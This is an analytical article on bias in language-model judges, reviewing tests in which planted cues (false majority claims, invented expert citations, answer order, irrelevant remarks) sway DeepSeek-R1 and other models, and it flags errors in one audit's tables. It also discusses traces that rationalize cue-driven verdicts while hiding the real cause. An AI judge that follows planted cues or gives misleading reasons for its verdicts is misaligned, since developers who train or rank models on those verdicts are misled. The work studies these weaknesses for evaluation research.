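# Large Reasoning Models as Judges and the Biases That Remain

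## How a language model judges, and how its biases are measured

A judge model is a language model that grades text, most often the answers of other language models. Developers use judge models because human graders are slow and expensive, and because most requests to a chatbot have no single correct reply that a program could check. The practice spread after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters on more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. They also found that a verdict on the same two answers could change, for instance when their order was swapped. Since 2025 many judge models have been reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they give a verdict. This reasoning might make verdicts less sensitive to irrelevant influences,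 make no difference, or produce justifications for biased verdicts.

### Formats and uses

In a pairwise comparison, the judge model reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or, sometimes, declares a tie. In multiple-choice selection, it picks one of several options. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025), for example, tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on exam questions with ten options. In scoring, the judge gives a single answer a number, say from 1 to 10, sometimes with a reference solution to compare against. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models being compared. Scoring avoids this, but absolute scores tend to drift more than relative verdicts when the judge model changes. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds that context easily sways a score when the judge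 has no reference answer, which is why most tests of bias use pairs.

The prompt is usually plain. For example, Ye and colleagues told the judge model to compare the answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then give a short explanation and its verdict as a letter in a fixed format. They also told it to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, so a verdict influenced by any of these violates an explicit instruction.

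Judge models rank outputs, help train reward models and produce scores for public leaderboards (Yagubyan, 2026, *The Coin Flip Judge?*). They are also used to build benchmarks and select training data (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026, *BiasScope*). On the leaderboard Arena-Hard, for example, a judge model compares each candidate's answers to 500 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model, and the candidate's score is its share of wins. When the verdict serves as a training reward, the model in training learns to produce whatever the judge favours. A bias in the judge can therefore pass into that model's behaviour as well as distort evaluation results.

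### What a reasoning model adds

A general model, such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, starts its reply immediately, while a reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o1, is trained to write out its reasoning at length first. This thinking trace may include a fresh solution to the question, second thoughts and corrections. DeepSeek-R1 puts it between two markers, so researchers can read it separately from the verdict. The difference between the two kinds of model is one of degree, since a prompt can also ask a general model to reason step by step. Zheng and colleagues tested such a prompt on mathematics questions where GPT-4 had to grade wrong answers. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt, 6 with a step-by-step prompt and 3 with a reference solution. Ye and colleagues later measured smaller gains from step-by-step prompts on preference data,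 from 0.7% for GPT-4-Turbo to 7% for GLM-4.

A judge model is "off the shelf" when people use it as released and steer it only through the prompt. The alternatives are judges trained further for the task, such as JudgeLM and Prometheus, and reward models, which output a single score instead of text. Reasoning models are usually used off the shelf, which also makes the effect of deliberation simpler to test, because no extra training on verdicts confounds the comparison.

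### The cues and where the catalogue came from

A cue is a feature of the prompt that is not a reliable sign of an answer's quality but may still change the verdict. The table gives an invented example of each cue for the question "What is the capital of Australia?", where Assistant A answers Canberra and Assistant B answers Sydney.

| Cue | What the tester changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer order | The place of each answer | Canberra stands first, then Sydney stands first |
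| Bandwagon | Adds a claim that most people prefer one answer | "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better" |
| Authority | Adds an invented citation or expert endorsement | "Sydney (Harlow, J., 2014, *Cities of the South*, p. 88)" |
| Reflection | Adds words that imitate reasoning near an answer | "wait, let me think about it" between the two answers |
| Refinement | Adds a statement that an answer has been improved | "Assistant B revised this answer after careful review" |
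| Distraction | Adds an irrelevant fact about an assistant | "Assistant B loves eating pasta" |
| Length | Pads an answer without adding information | Sydney, restated in four sentences |
| Model name | Replaces the neutral label with a known name | "GPT-4" in place of "Assistant B" |
| Identity | Adds a note on who the assistant supposedly is | "Assistant B identifies as female" |
| Tone | Rewrites an answer with emotion | "Regrettably, and it pains me to say so, Sydney" |

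Position bias occurs when the order of the answers changes a judge's verdict. It was the most striking finding of Zheng and colleagues, who also described a preference for long answers. Their test of whether models prefer their own output was inconclusive. To test for position bias, they asked GPT-3.5 each question twice to get pairs of very similar answers, then showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. The test was hard, since people could not always tell the two answers apart either.

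Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) widened the list to six in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, which introduced a benchmark called CoBBLEr. They separated biases that appear under an ordinary prompt, such as order and length bias, from biases that the tester induces by adding a sentence, such as a false claim about what most people prefer. Across 16 models, about 40% of comparisons showed signs of bias. Ye and colleagues then collected twelve biases in CALM, a framework in which a second language model rewrites an answer or a template alters the prompt, and the tester checks whether the verdict changes. Wang and colleagues tested four of these cues on reasoning models and added the reflection cue, which they found while trying to explain a preference for the last answer.

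Lists of known biases are incomplete. BiasScope, by Lai and colleagues, searches for new ones automatically by having one model perturb answers and analyse another model's misjudgments. It found 14 to 48 effective biases in each of seven small open models, including preferences for novel information and for answers that match the source text word for word. A judge's robustness to the standard cues is therefore not evidence that it lacks other biases.

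The label "bias" can also be disputed. An invented citation on a wrong answer may mislead a judge model, but a judge that marks an answer down for a dubious citation may be reasoning soundly. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) raise this doubt about their own authority test in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, because some of its citations were implausible. Only a test with real sources could settle the matter.

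### Accuracy and robustness rate

Tests of these cues use two kinds of tasks. A preference task is a comparison whose correct answer comes from recorded preferences, typically a pair in which one response is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". A factual task is a question with a checkable answer, such as a chemistry problem. The labels in preference tasks are less reliable, because some rejected responses may be as good as the chosen ones.

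Take $N$ items. Let $y_i$ be the verdict on item $i$ without the cue, $\hat{y}_i$ the verdict with it, and $y_i^*$ the correct verdict. Accuracy without and with the cue is the share of correct verdicts:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(y_i = y_i^*), \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{cue}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i^*).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the tester adds the cue, whether or not they were correct:

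$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(y_i = \hat{y}_i).$$

A cue can flip many of a judge model's verdicts while barely changing its accuracy. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs and gets 70 right. The tester adds a cue, and 20 verdicts flip, 11 from right to wrong and 9 from wrong to right. The judge now gets 68 right.

| | Right with the cue | Wrong with the cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
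| Right without the cue | 59 | 11 | 70 |
| Wrong without the cue | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

Accuracy drops only from 0.70 to 0.68, but the robustness rate is 0.80. When a judge chooses between two answers, the change in accuracy depends on the difference between the number of right-to-wrong flips and wrong-to-right flips, while the robustness rate depends on their sum. Accuracy can therefore stay level while a fifth of the verdicts depend on something irrelevant. The 20 flips in every 100 verdicts matter more than the two-point drop to anyone who uses individual verdicts to reward a response or discard a training example.

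A cue's effect on accuracy also depends on which answer carries it. If the tester always attaches the cue to the wrong answer, a judge model that trusts it loses accuracy, and one that distrusts it gains accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues saw this in typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text. The median model's accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.81 when an invented citation was attached to the worse answer, and fell to 0.41 when it was attached to the better one. The rise did not reflect better judgment, since the verdicts depended on the citation and not on the quality of the answers. A sound test puts the cue on each answer in turn.

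On multiple-choice questions, a verdict can move from one wrong option to another without changing accuracy. Wang and colleagues define the multiple-choice score as right or wrong, so their robustness rate, taken literally, would count such a move as no change.

### Why a test needs a repeat without the cue

A robustness rate of 0.90 means that one verdict in ten changed when the cue was added, but the cue may not have caused any of those changes. Language models usually pick each next word with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable word. At 0.7, the value Ye and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used in their tests, it regularly picks less probable words, so two runs on the same prompt can end in different verdicts.

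If a judge model chooses answer A on a given pair with probability $p$, two independent runs agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This is 1 for a pair on which the model always gives the same verdict and 0.68 for a pair with $p = 0.8$. In a set of 100 pairs, with 70 of the first kind and 30 of the second, two runs will agree on about $70 + 30 \times 0.68 \approx 90$ pairs. The "robustness rate" is therefore about 0.90 even though no cue has been added.

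Sending the original prompt twice shows how much a judge's verdicts vary by chance. The share of verdicts that match between the two runs is the consistency rate (CR), the baseline for interpreting the robustness rate. Ye and colleagues measured the CR of six general models from 2024 and found values between 0.86 and 0.93 on preference data. GPT-4-Turbo had a robustness rate of 0.85 under an authority cue, close to its CR of 0.86 with no cue, so the result is little evidence of bias. Under a bandwagon cue its robustness rate was 0.64, which is 22 points below its CR and far too wide a gap to be chance.

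Lukassen and colleagues turn this gap into a measure, the excess:

$$E = \mathrm{CR} - \mathrm{RR}.$$

They also work out how far to trust it. Let the cue acting alone change a share $q$ of the verdicts, and chance acting alone a share $r = 1 - \mathrm{CR}$. With only two possible verdicts, one that both the cue and chance reverse ends up where it started, so a verdict differs from the original only when exactly one of them acts. If the two act independently,

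$$1 - \mathrm{RR} = q(1-r) + (1-q)r, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad E = q(1-2r).$$

If a judge model has a consistency rate of 0.90 and a cue changes 20 verdicts in 100, chance reverses 2 of those 20 and flips 8 of the other 80. The tester sees 18 + 8 = 26 changes, against 10 in the plain repeat, and calculates an excess of 0.16 instead of the true 0.20. The excess can understate a cue's effect but cannot overstate it, provided chance changes verdicts as often on prompts with the cue as on those without.

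Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation between runs but does not remove it. *LLM Judges as Raters (2026)*, an audit of essay scoring, attributed 38% to 100% of the variance between repeats to sampling at temperature 0.7, depending on the judge model. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judge models ten times each at temperature zero through one cloud platform. On Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between identical runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause but suspects the way servers batch and route requests. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models judge the same comparisons 50 times at temperature 1.0. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for their question. Position bias may account for part of that figure, because the order of the answers varied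 at random between runs. About three questions in ten had no dissenting verdicts, and a similar share had more than 20% dissent.

Newer models still need the baseline. Lukassen and colleagues sent preference prompts twice to five judge models from 2026 and got the same verdict in 91% to 98% of cases, with Qwen3.8-27B, run at temperature zero, near the bottom of that range. Ignoring such differences in consistency can reverse a comparison. Their median typed decision model appeared more robust than the median 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests by robustness rate, but in only three by excess over the baseline, because the typed models almost never change a verdict by chance. Comparisons of reasoning models with general ones can go wrong in the same way. Two long thinking traces can diverge at many points and still reach the same verdict, so we can't assume that the two kinds of model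 are equally consistent. Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and reported accuracy and robustness rate but no consistency rate. They averaged three runs, which makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't remove the chance flips.

A judge model can be highly consistent and still biased, as a model that always chose the first answer would be. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that agreed with themselves almost perfectly but had a strong position bias. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures stability under repetition separately from stability under a change of order, and concludes from tests of 15 judge models that position bias is not due to chance.

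### Three hypotheses about thinking

Reasoning may protect a judge from bias because the model can work out the answer itself before it weighs the candidates, which gives it a reason to reject a false majority opinion. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges (2025)* takes this view and attributes the greater robustness of thinking models to their attending to substance over length or order. If this is right, the excess should shrink when a tester switches thinking on and as the trace gets longer. The benefit should be larger on factual tasks, where the model can check an answer, than on preference tasks, where there is often nothing to check.

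Thinking may instead have no effect on bias. A cue could act on the model's reading of the prompt before the trace begins, or on the final choice after it ends. The excess would then be the same with and without thinking. Accuracy could still rise, because the model may solve more problems correctly while remaining just as easy to sway on close calls. A gain in accuracy alone is therefore not evidence that thinking reduces bias.

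The rationalization hypothesis holds that the cue still changes the verdict, but the model gives other reasons in its trace. Wang and colleagues describe something similar in DeepSeek-R1, whose traces maintain an "illusion of independent judgment" when it is given a false majority opinion. Ye and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in general models. When they told judge models that an answer was a refined version, the scores went up but the written justifications never mentioned the refinement. When the cue was an invented citation, however, the judge models openly gave it as a reason. This open deference to authority is a bias but not a rationalization, because a reader of the explanation can see what went wrong.

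Verdict counts can test whether reasoning protects a judge from bias, but they cannot show whether the reasoning is irrelevant to the bias or rationalizes it, because the bias would still shift verdicts in both cases. Telling those two apart requires reading the reasoning traces. The cleanest evidence on the verdicts themselves comes from testing the same model, with the same weights, with its thinking phase on and off. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 belong to one family, but they differ in training as well as in thinking, so a gap between them could come from either.

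The baseline also matters when reading traces. To call a trace a rationalization, a researcher must know that the cue caused the verdict, and a single flip does not establish that. In the worked example above, 26 verdicts changed after the tester added the cue, but 8 of them changed by chance alone, so the traces for those 8 would contain no hidden influence to find.

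## DeepSeek-R1 under false majorities, cited experts and reordered answers

In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Wang and colleagues published the first audit of reasoning models as judges. They concluded that reasoning models remain susceptible to all the standard cues, hold up better than general models on factual tasks, and favour the last answer. Their tables support only part of these conclusions. R1 resists the cues better on several tests than the results headings suggest, and some of the numbers cannot be right.

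### The models and the questions

The abstract names both OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, but o1 appears in none of the tables. Wang and colleagues posted the audit on 14 April 2025 and revised it four days later, but the revision still has results for only two reasoning models, both from DeepSeek. A list on Hugging Face includes the audit among papers accepted by the Conference on Language Modeling.

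Each reasoning model in the audit has a general counterpart. R1's counterpart is DeepSeek-V3. The smaller R1-70b is a distilled model: DeepSeek trained Llama 3.3 70B, a general model, to imitate R1's reasoning, so Llama is its counterpart. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, has no reasoning counterpart. If R1 resists a cue better than V3, and R1-70b better than Llama, the most likely cause is the reasoning training, although it changed other things about the models too.

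The judges evaluated 800 items, 100 from each of eight sets. Four of the sets are preference datasets named after direct preference optimization (DPO), a method of training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Emerton-DPO covers a mixture of tasks, Orca-DPO has answers to academic questions in the style of a teaching assistant, Py-DPO has programming solutions, and Truthy-DPO has pairs that differ in factual accuracy. The other four sets are Math, Chemistry, History and Psychology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with ten options each.

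The sample prompt for the bandwagon test ends with an instruction for the judge to reply with just a letter. The audit therefore compares long reasoning with none, rather than with the few lines GPT-4o or V3 would write if prompted to reason step by step.

One hundred items is a small number. At an accuracy of 0.7, the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance deviation, is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/100} \approx 0.046$, or nearly 5 points. A comparison of the same items with and without a cue has its own error. Each item adds $-1$, $0$ or $+1$ to the change in the number of correct verdicts, so if a share $f$ of the verdicts flips and accuracy changes by $d$, then

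$$\mathrm{SE}(d) = \sqrt{\frac{f - d^2}{N}}.$$

In the bandwagon test, R1's result changes by 4 to 5 points on each preference set. A 5-point change on one set could easily be due to chance, but a 15-point change could not.

### False majorities

To test the bandwagon cue, Wang and colleagues added a sentence claiming that a 90% majority favoured the answer that the dataset counts as wrong. The table gives accuracy on the preference sets without and with the sentence, and the average loss in points.

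| Judge | Emerton | Orca | Py | Truthy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.73 → 0.37 | 0.71 → 0.54 | 0.74 → 0.58 | 0.63 → 0.50 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.70 → 0.25 | 0.78 → 0.42 | 0.75 → 0.45 | 0.62 → 0.43 | 32.5 |
| R1-70b | 0.73 → 0.29 | 0.70 → 0.35 | 0.65 → 0.53 | 0.62 → 0.42 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.75 → 0.19 | 0.67 → 0.35 | 0.85 → 0.55 | 0.68 → 0.40 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 → 0.65 | 0.72 → 0.65 | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 7.3 |

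In the audit, R1's accuracy on Emerton fell from 0.73 to 0.37 when it was told that most people disagreed. Its robustness rate was 0.62, so 38 verdicts in 100 flipped. For accuracy to fall by 36 points, 37 of its 73 correct verdicts must have become wrong and one wrong verdict must have become correct. By the same arithmetic, V3 lost 45 of its 70 correct verdicts, Llama 61 of 75 and GPT-4o 15 of 76.

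One heading in the audit reads that reasoning models "tend to be more vulnerable to bandwagon bias", and the next describes the two kinds of model as similarly resilient on preference data. Neither matches the averages. R1 lost about 21 points and V3 lost 33, and R1 lost less than V3 on each of the four sets. Each average has a standard error slightly above 2 points, so the 12-point gap is nearly four times its own standard error. Reasoning models look more vulnerable only in comparison with GPT-4o, which lost 7 points. GPT-4o has no thinking phase, so something else in its training must account for its resistance. The difference between the two companies' general models was also larger than the difference between R1 and V3.

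The evidence from the other pair is weaker. R1-70b lost 28 points of accuracy on average and Llama lost 37, but two of Llama's figures are impossible as printed, because accuracy can't fall by more than the share of verdicts that change. On Py-DPO, Llama's accuracy falls by 30 points, but its robustness rate of 0.77 means that only 23 verdicts in 100 changed. On Truthy-DPO, it falls by 28 points, but only 19 verdicts in 100 changed. If the robustness rates are correct, Llama's average loss is at most about 33 points. That is at most about 5 points more than R1-70b's, a difference that could be due to chance.

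The loss also varied by preference dataset. Averaged over the five judges, it was 38 points on Emerton, 26 on Orca, 19 on Py-DPO and 17 on Truthy-DPO. The last two contain programs and factual claims that a judge can partly check. Preference and factual tasks therefore differ by degree, and some preference datasets are closer to factual tasks than others.

On the exam questions, the false majority had almost no effect on any judge. Averaged over the four subjects, accuracy fell by 2 points for R1, 3 for V3, 3 for R1-70b and 1 for GPT-4o, and rose by half a point for Llama. Wang and colleagues credit reasoning models with superior resilience here because their accuracy was higher both with and without the cue. This is true of R1 on Math, where it scored 0.92 before the cue and V3 scored 0.56, but that gap reflects skill at mathematics rather than resistance to the cue. R1's Math accuracy fell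 to 0.82 with the cue, one of the two largest single losses in the factual half of this test. With 20 comparisons in the table, though, a loss of that size is weak evidence. R1-70b had no advantage in accuracy or resilience. Its accuracy on Math and Chemistry was among the lowest, and it changed more verdicts than any other judge.

The same table has a copying error. R1's entries for History and Psychology are identical (0.82 without the cue, 0.80 with it, and a robustness rate of 0.93), and so are R1-70b's (0.75, 0.68 and 0.74). The revision of 18 April did not correct this. The bandwagon figures almost certainly belong to Psychology, because in the other three tests R1 scored between 0.69 and 0.74 on History without any cue, and 0.82 or 0.83 on Psychology. If so, the audit has no usable result for how either reasoning model judged History questions under a false majority. This gap matters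 because History is the subject on which R1 was later most swayed by an invented expert.

### Cited experts

For the authority cue, the tester again supported the wrong answer, this time by citing an expert or a publication. On the preference sets, the cue did not lower any model's accuracy by much and sometimes raised it. On Emerton, R1's accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81 and GPT-4o's from 0.66 to 0.80. On the other three sets, R1's accuracy changed by at most 3 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the citation prompts a more thorough internal check of the answer it supports. This fits R1's gain, but GPT-4o gained slightly more and has no thinking phase for such a check.

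A simpler explanation is that the citations looked bad. In the audit's example, the question is which song the Rolling Stones were playing when a man was killed at the 1969 Altamont concert. The answer with the cue gives the song's title, then cites a book called *Principles of Information Verification*. A reader might well mark that answer down, since a general handbook is a strange source for a fact about a concert. The typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested gained accuracy in the same way. Wang and colleagues never attached a citation to the better answer, so the gains they found could reflect either better judgment or distrust of citations.

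Things went differently on the exam questions. The table gives the points of accuracy that each judge lost to the expert.

| Judge | Math | Chemistry | History | Psychology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 13 | 17 | 12 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27 | 31 | 18 | 12 | 22.0 |
| R1-70b | 19 | 2 | 32 | 26 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 12 | 20 | 17 | 6 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 | gain of 1 | 2 | 6.5 |

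R1 lost half as much as V3 on average, but the whole difference comes from Math, where V3 lost 27 points and R1 lost 3, and Chemistry, where V3 lost 31 and R1 lost 13. In History and Psychology the two lost practically the same amount. Reasoning also did little for R1's accuracy in History and Psychology without the cue, where it led V3 by only 2 and 4 points, compared with 34 in Math and 40 in Chemistry. A model can work out a chemistry problem step by step and find that the professor is wrong. It can't derive the consequences of a nineteenth-century reform that way, so it has to rely on its memory, which a longer trace doesn't improve.

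This is the best evidence in the audit for the hypothesis that reasoning protects a judge by letting it solve the problem itself, but it also limits the hypothesis to problems that reasoning can solve. The distilled model, R1-70b, fits less well. It lost 20 points on average against Llama's 14, and its 32-point loss on History, from 0.61 to 0.29, is the largest in the table. Imitating R1's reasoning evidently did not give the model R1's resistance. Without the cue, R1-70b and Llama both scored 0.40 on Chemistry, as one would expect if resistance comes from finding the answer and not from writing a trace.

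Wang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models handle authority better on preference tasks than on factual ones, because the models more readily believe an expert on technical matters. But the cues differed between the two kinds of task. In the audit's example from a preference set, the cue is a book reference in brackets after the answer. In its example from History, a "renowned history expert at Harvard University" explicitly endorses the favoured option, and the cue spells out that option's content. The endorsement is a much stronger cue. Until someone tests the same wording on both kinds of task, we can't rule out that the wording alone explains the difference.

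### When a majority or an expert is evidence

Following these cues may not be a bias at all. If the right answer to a comparison is whichever response most people prefer, then a judge that changes its verdict after learning of a 90% majority is using relevant evidence. An expert's opinion on a point of history is also relevant evidence.

A short calculation shows how little trust the cue needs. Suppose a judge thinks answer B is better with probability $p$, and then reads that most people prefer A. It gives probability $t$ to the sentence being the report of a real vote, which would favour the better answer, and probability $1-t$ to its being an invention that somebody attached to one of the two answers at random. If A is better, the judge would see this sentence with probability $t + (1-t)/2$, and if B is better, with probability $(1-t)/2$. Bayes' rule gives the odds for A as

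$$\frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{1+t}{1-t},$$

which exceed 1 when $t > 2p - 1$. The judges in the audit agreed with the preference labels about 70% of the time. A judge that is 70% sure of B should switch to A as soon as it thinks the reported majority more than 40% likely to be real. A judge that is 97% sure, as R1 might be on a mathematics problem, should switch only if it is more than 94% sure that the vote took place.

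The results fit this picture in one other way. The next table gives the change in accuracy, in points, averaged over all five judges and the four sets of each kind.

| Cue in favour of the wrong answer | Preference sets | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Most people prefer it | −25 | −2 |
| An expert or publication supports it | +2 | −14.5 |

The judges lost accuracy to majority cues where popularity is relevant and to expert cues where expertise is relevant. Confidence alone would not explain this. V3 got only 56% of the mathematics problems right without a cue, so it could hardly have been sure of its answers, yet a majority cue lowered its accuracy by 2 points and a professor cue by 27. The different wording of the two authority cues may explain part of the pattern, but a judge that weighed testimony sensibly would show a similar one.

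The reply to the objection is that the reported majority did not exist. A judge could not know that the sentence was always attached to the wrong answer in this test, but it could notice that the sentence names no poll or voters and that nothing in the prompt supports it. It could also consider who probably wrote the sentence. A developer who had real votes on a pair of answers would have little reason to pay for a model's verdict, and whoever wrote the losing answer has the most to gain from planting a false vote. A judge that grades text from unknown sources therefore has good grounds to keep $t$ low in the calculation. Copying even a real vote would not be justified, because it would give the developer no new information.

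The preference labels weaken the objection further. Wang and colleagues describe the pairs as labelled by humans, but people did not label the pairs in Orca-DPO. *Preference Packing* (2026), which uses the same dataset for training, reports that the dataset's makers built the response pairs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial from the data-labelling company Argilla, adds that the labels rest on an assumption that the OpenAI model's response is better. When Argilla had GPT-4 Turbo rate all 12,859 pairs, the ratings reversed the order in about 2,000 and were tied in about 4,000. A model trained on the 5,922 pairs left after this check and some further filtering did better than one trained on the full set. GPT-4 Turbo is a judge model with biases of its own, so its ratings do not settle which labels are right. Still, the "correct" answer is doubtful for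 nearly half of the pairs, and a statement about what people prefer is weaker evidence about a label when no person assigned it.

The noisy labels also help explain why R1 had no lead on these sets to begin with. In the bandwagon test, its average accuracy before the cue was 0.70, against 0.71 for V3 and 0.73 for GPT-4o. In the audit's bandwagon example, a user asks for the best restaurant nearby, and both answers explain that an AI has no location to search from. The answers differ only slightly, so a sentence about the majority could plausibly tip the verdict.

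The label "bias" fits the bandwagon result in a practical sense. A developer wants a judge whose verdict does not depend on a claim that anyone can type, and R1 lost half of its correct verdicts on Emerton when such a claim was added. It is less clear that this was unreasonable, since the sample prompt never told R1 to disregard popularity. Wang and colleagues found that telling the judges to resist social influence restored much of the lost accuracy on Truthy-DPO, as one would expect if the judges had been treating the claim as information.

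### Answer order

Position bias can't be defended in the same way, because an answer's place in the prompt carries no information about its quality. On the preference sets, Wang and colleagues put the correct answer first in one run and second in another. R1 scored 0.60 on Emerton when the correct answer came first and 0.85 when it came second. It therefore chose the second answer in 40% of verdicts in the first run and 85% in the second, an average of $(0.40 + 0.85)/2 = 0.625$, compared with 0.5 for an unbiased judge.

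The audit reports this as a consistent preference for the last option among reasoning models. The gap (accuracy when the correct answer is second minus accuracy when it is first) varies widely between sets and models.

| Judge | Emerton | Orca | Py | Truthy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | +25 | +11 | +3 | +5 | +11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +54 | +32 | +32 | +20 | +34.5 |
| R1-70b | +11 | −5 | +5 | +9 | +5.0 |
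| GPT-4o | −14 | −4 | −6 | +7 | −4.3 |

V3, a general model, leaned towards the second answer about three times as strongly as R1 did. On Emerton it scored 0.39 with the correct answer first and 0.93 with it second, so it chose the second answer in 77% of cases. R1's gaps on Py-DPO and Truthy-DPO could be due to chance, as could most of R1-70b's. GPT-4o leaned slightly towards the first answer. Llama leaned strongly that way on Emerton, where it scored 0.90 with the correct answer first and 0.65 with it second.

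Wang and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reason at length before concluding learns to treat whatever comes last as the conclusion. They tested this by inserting a phrase such as "let me think about it" between the answers. They acknowledge that V3 also prefers the last answer, which they attribute to training data that the DeepSeek models share. The table favours a shared origin, because R1's preference is a third as strong as V3's and should be stronger if it came from learning to reason. R1 may have inherited the preference and lost part of it by reading both answers through before choosing. Other differences in training may also have reduced it.

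When the correct option on the exam questions was moved to the first or last of ten places, R1's accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of its accuracy in the original order in every subject. In Math it scored 0.96 with the correct option last and 0.97 in the original order, and its robustness rate was 0.99. V3's accuracy changed much more, and it favored the first place over the last, the opposite of its preference on pairs. In Chemistry it scored 0.57 with the correct option first and 0.37 with it last. A model's preference for first or last place is therefore specific to the format, so measuring it on pairs does not show a developer how the same judge will behave on a longer list.

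R1's stability on History is the most informative part of the result because it got only about 70% of those questions right. Reordering the ten options didn't change its score, so R1 seems able to ignore their order even when it is unsure of the answer. On the same questions, citing an invented professor lowered its score by 17 points. R1 treated the professor's claim as content and had no independent way to refute it.

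### An irrelevant sentence

In the distraction test, the prompt included a sentence such as "Answer B will go hiking this weekend", about the correct answer in one condition and the wrong answer in the other. When the sentence was about the correct answer, R1's accuracy on Emerton fell from 0.68 to 0.56. The 18% decrease given in the audit's text is this 12-point loss as a share of 0.68. R1 lost 5 or 6 points on the other preference sets and at most 4 on the exam questions. V3 lost 30 points on Emerton and 20 on Orca, and GPT-4o lost 24 on Emerton.

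Wang and colleagues explain the losses as derailment, in which the model tries to make sense of the hiking remark and loses track of the question. Such confusion should lower accuracy whichever answer the remark is about, but when the remark was about the wrong answer, accuracy on Emerton rose to 0.82 for R1 and from 0.80 to 0.89 for GPT-4o. The remark moved the judges' verdicts against whichever answer it mentioned.

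R1's results in the distraction test, though, may reflect the order of the answers. The gap between the test's two conditions was 26 points on Emerton, 8 on Orca, 4 on Py-DPO and 6 on Truthy-DPO. In the order test, which had no distracting sentence, the gaps were 25, 11, 3 and 5. V3's scores on Emerton were also similar in the two tests, at 0.40 and 0.90 under distraction and 0.39 and 0.93 under reordering. The description of the distraction test does not mention holding the order of the answers fixed. If the correct answer came first in one condition and second in the other, position bias alone would produce these numbers, and the hiking sentence would have had almost no effect on R1. Position bias doesn't explain GPT-4o's result, because on Emerton GPT-4o favoured the first answer in the order test and moved sharply the other way under distraction.

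The audit's conclusion that distraction harms reasoning models less than general ones rests mainly on R1-70b, which lost 4 points on Emerton while Llama lost 20. Averaged across the four preference sets, R1 lost 7 points and GPT-4o lost 8.

### Baselines that do not agree

Each of the four tests began with a run without any cue, on what should have been the same questions. The accuracies from those runs should therefore differ only by chance, but they often differ by far more.

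| Judge and set | Bandwagon test | Authority test | Order test | Distraction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Chemistry | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1, History | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| R1-70b, History | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| R1-70b, Psychology | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Emerton | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The copying error explains the odd History figures in the bandwagon column but not R1-70b's 0.09 on Psychology, which is below the 0.10 expected from random guessing among ten options. A new sample of questions would not make a judge that gets about 70% of the answers right score below chance. A more likely cause is a fault in how the testers' program read its replies. GPT-4o's accuracy on Chemistry was 0.53 in two tests and 0.30 in another, and Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

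Comparisons within one test are therefore the safest, because the runs with and without the cue presumably used the same questions and the same program. Even these need care. R1 appears to gain 5 points on Chemistry under a false majority, from 0.76 to 0.81, but 0.81 would be a loss of 10 to 14 points from the 0.91 to 0.95 it scored without a cue in the other tests. The evidence that false majorities don't affect R1 on factual questions is thus weak in Chemistry and missing in History, and R1 lost 10 points in Math. Psychology is the only subject with a clear result that the majority did not affect.

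The robustness rates have problems of their own. In the order test, three of V3's entries on preference sets have the same fault as Llama's in the bandwagon test, with accuracy changing by more than the share of flipped verdicts. The audit also did not rerun the unmodified prompts, which affects robustness rates more than changes in accuracy. Random variation between runs could produce a robustness rate of 0.80 but not a 36-point fall in accuracy, because two runs of the same prompt have the same expected accuracy.

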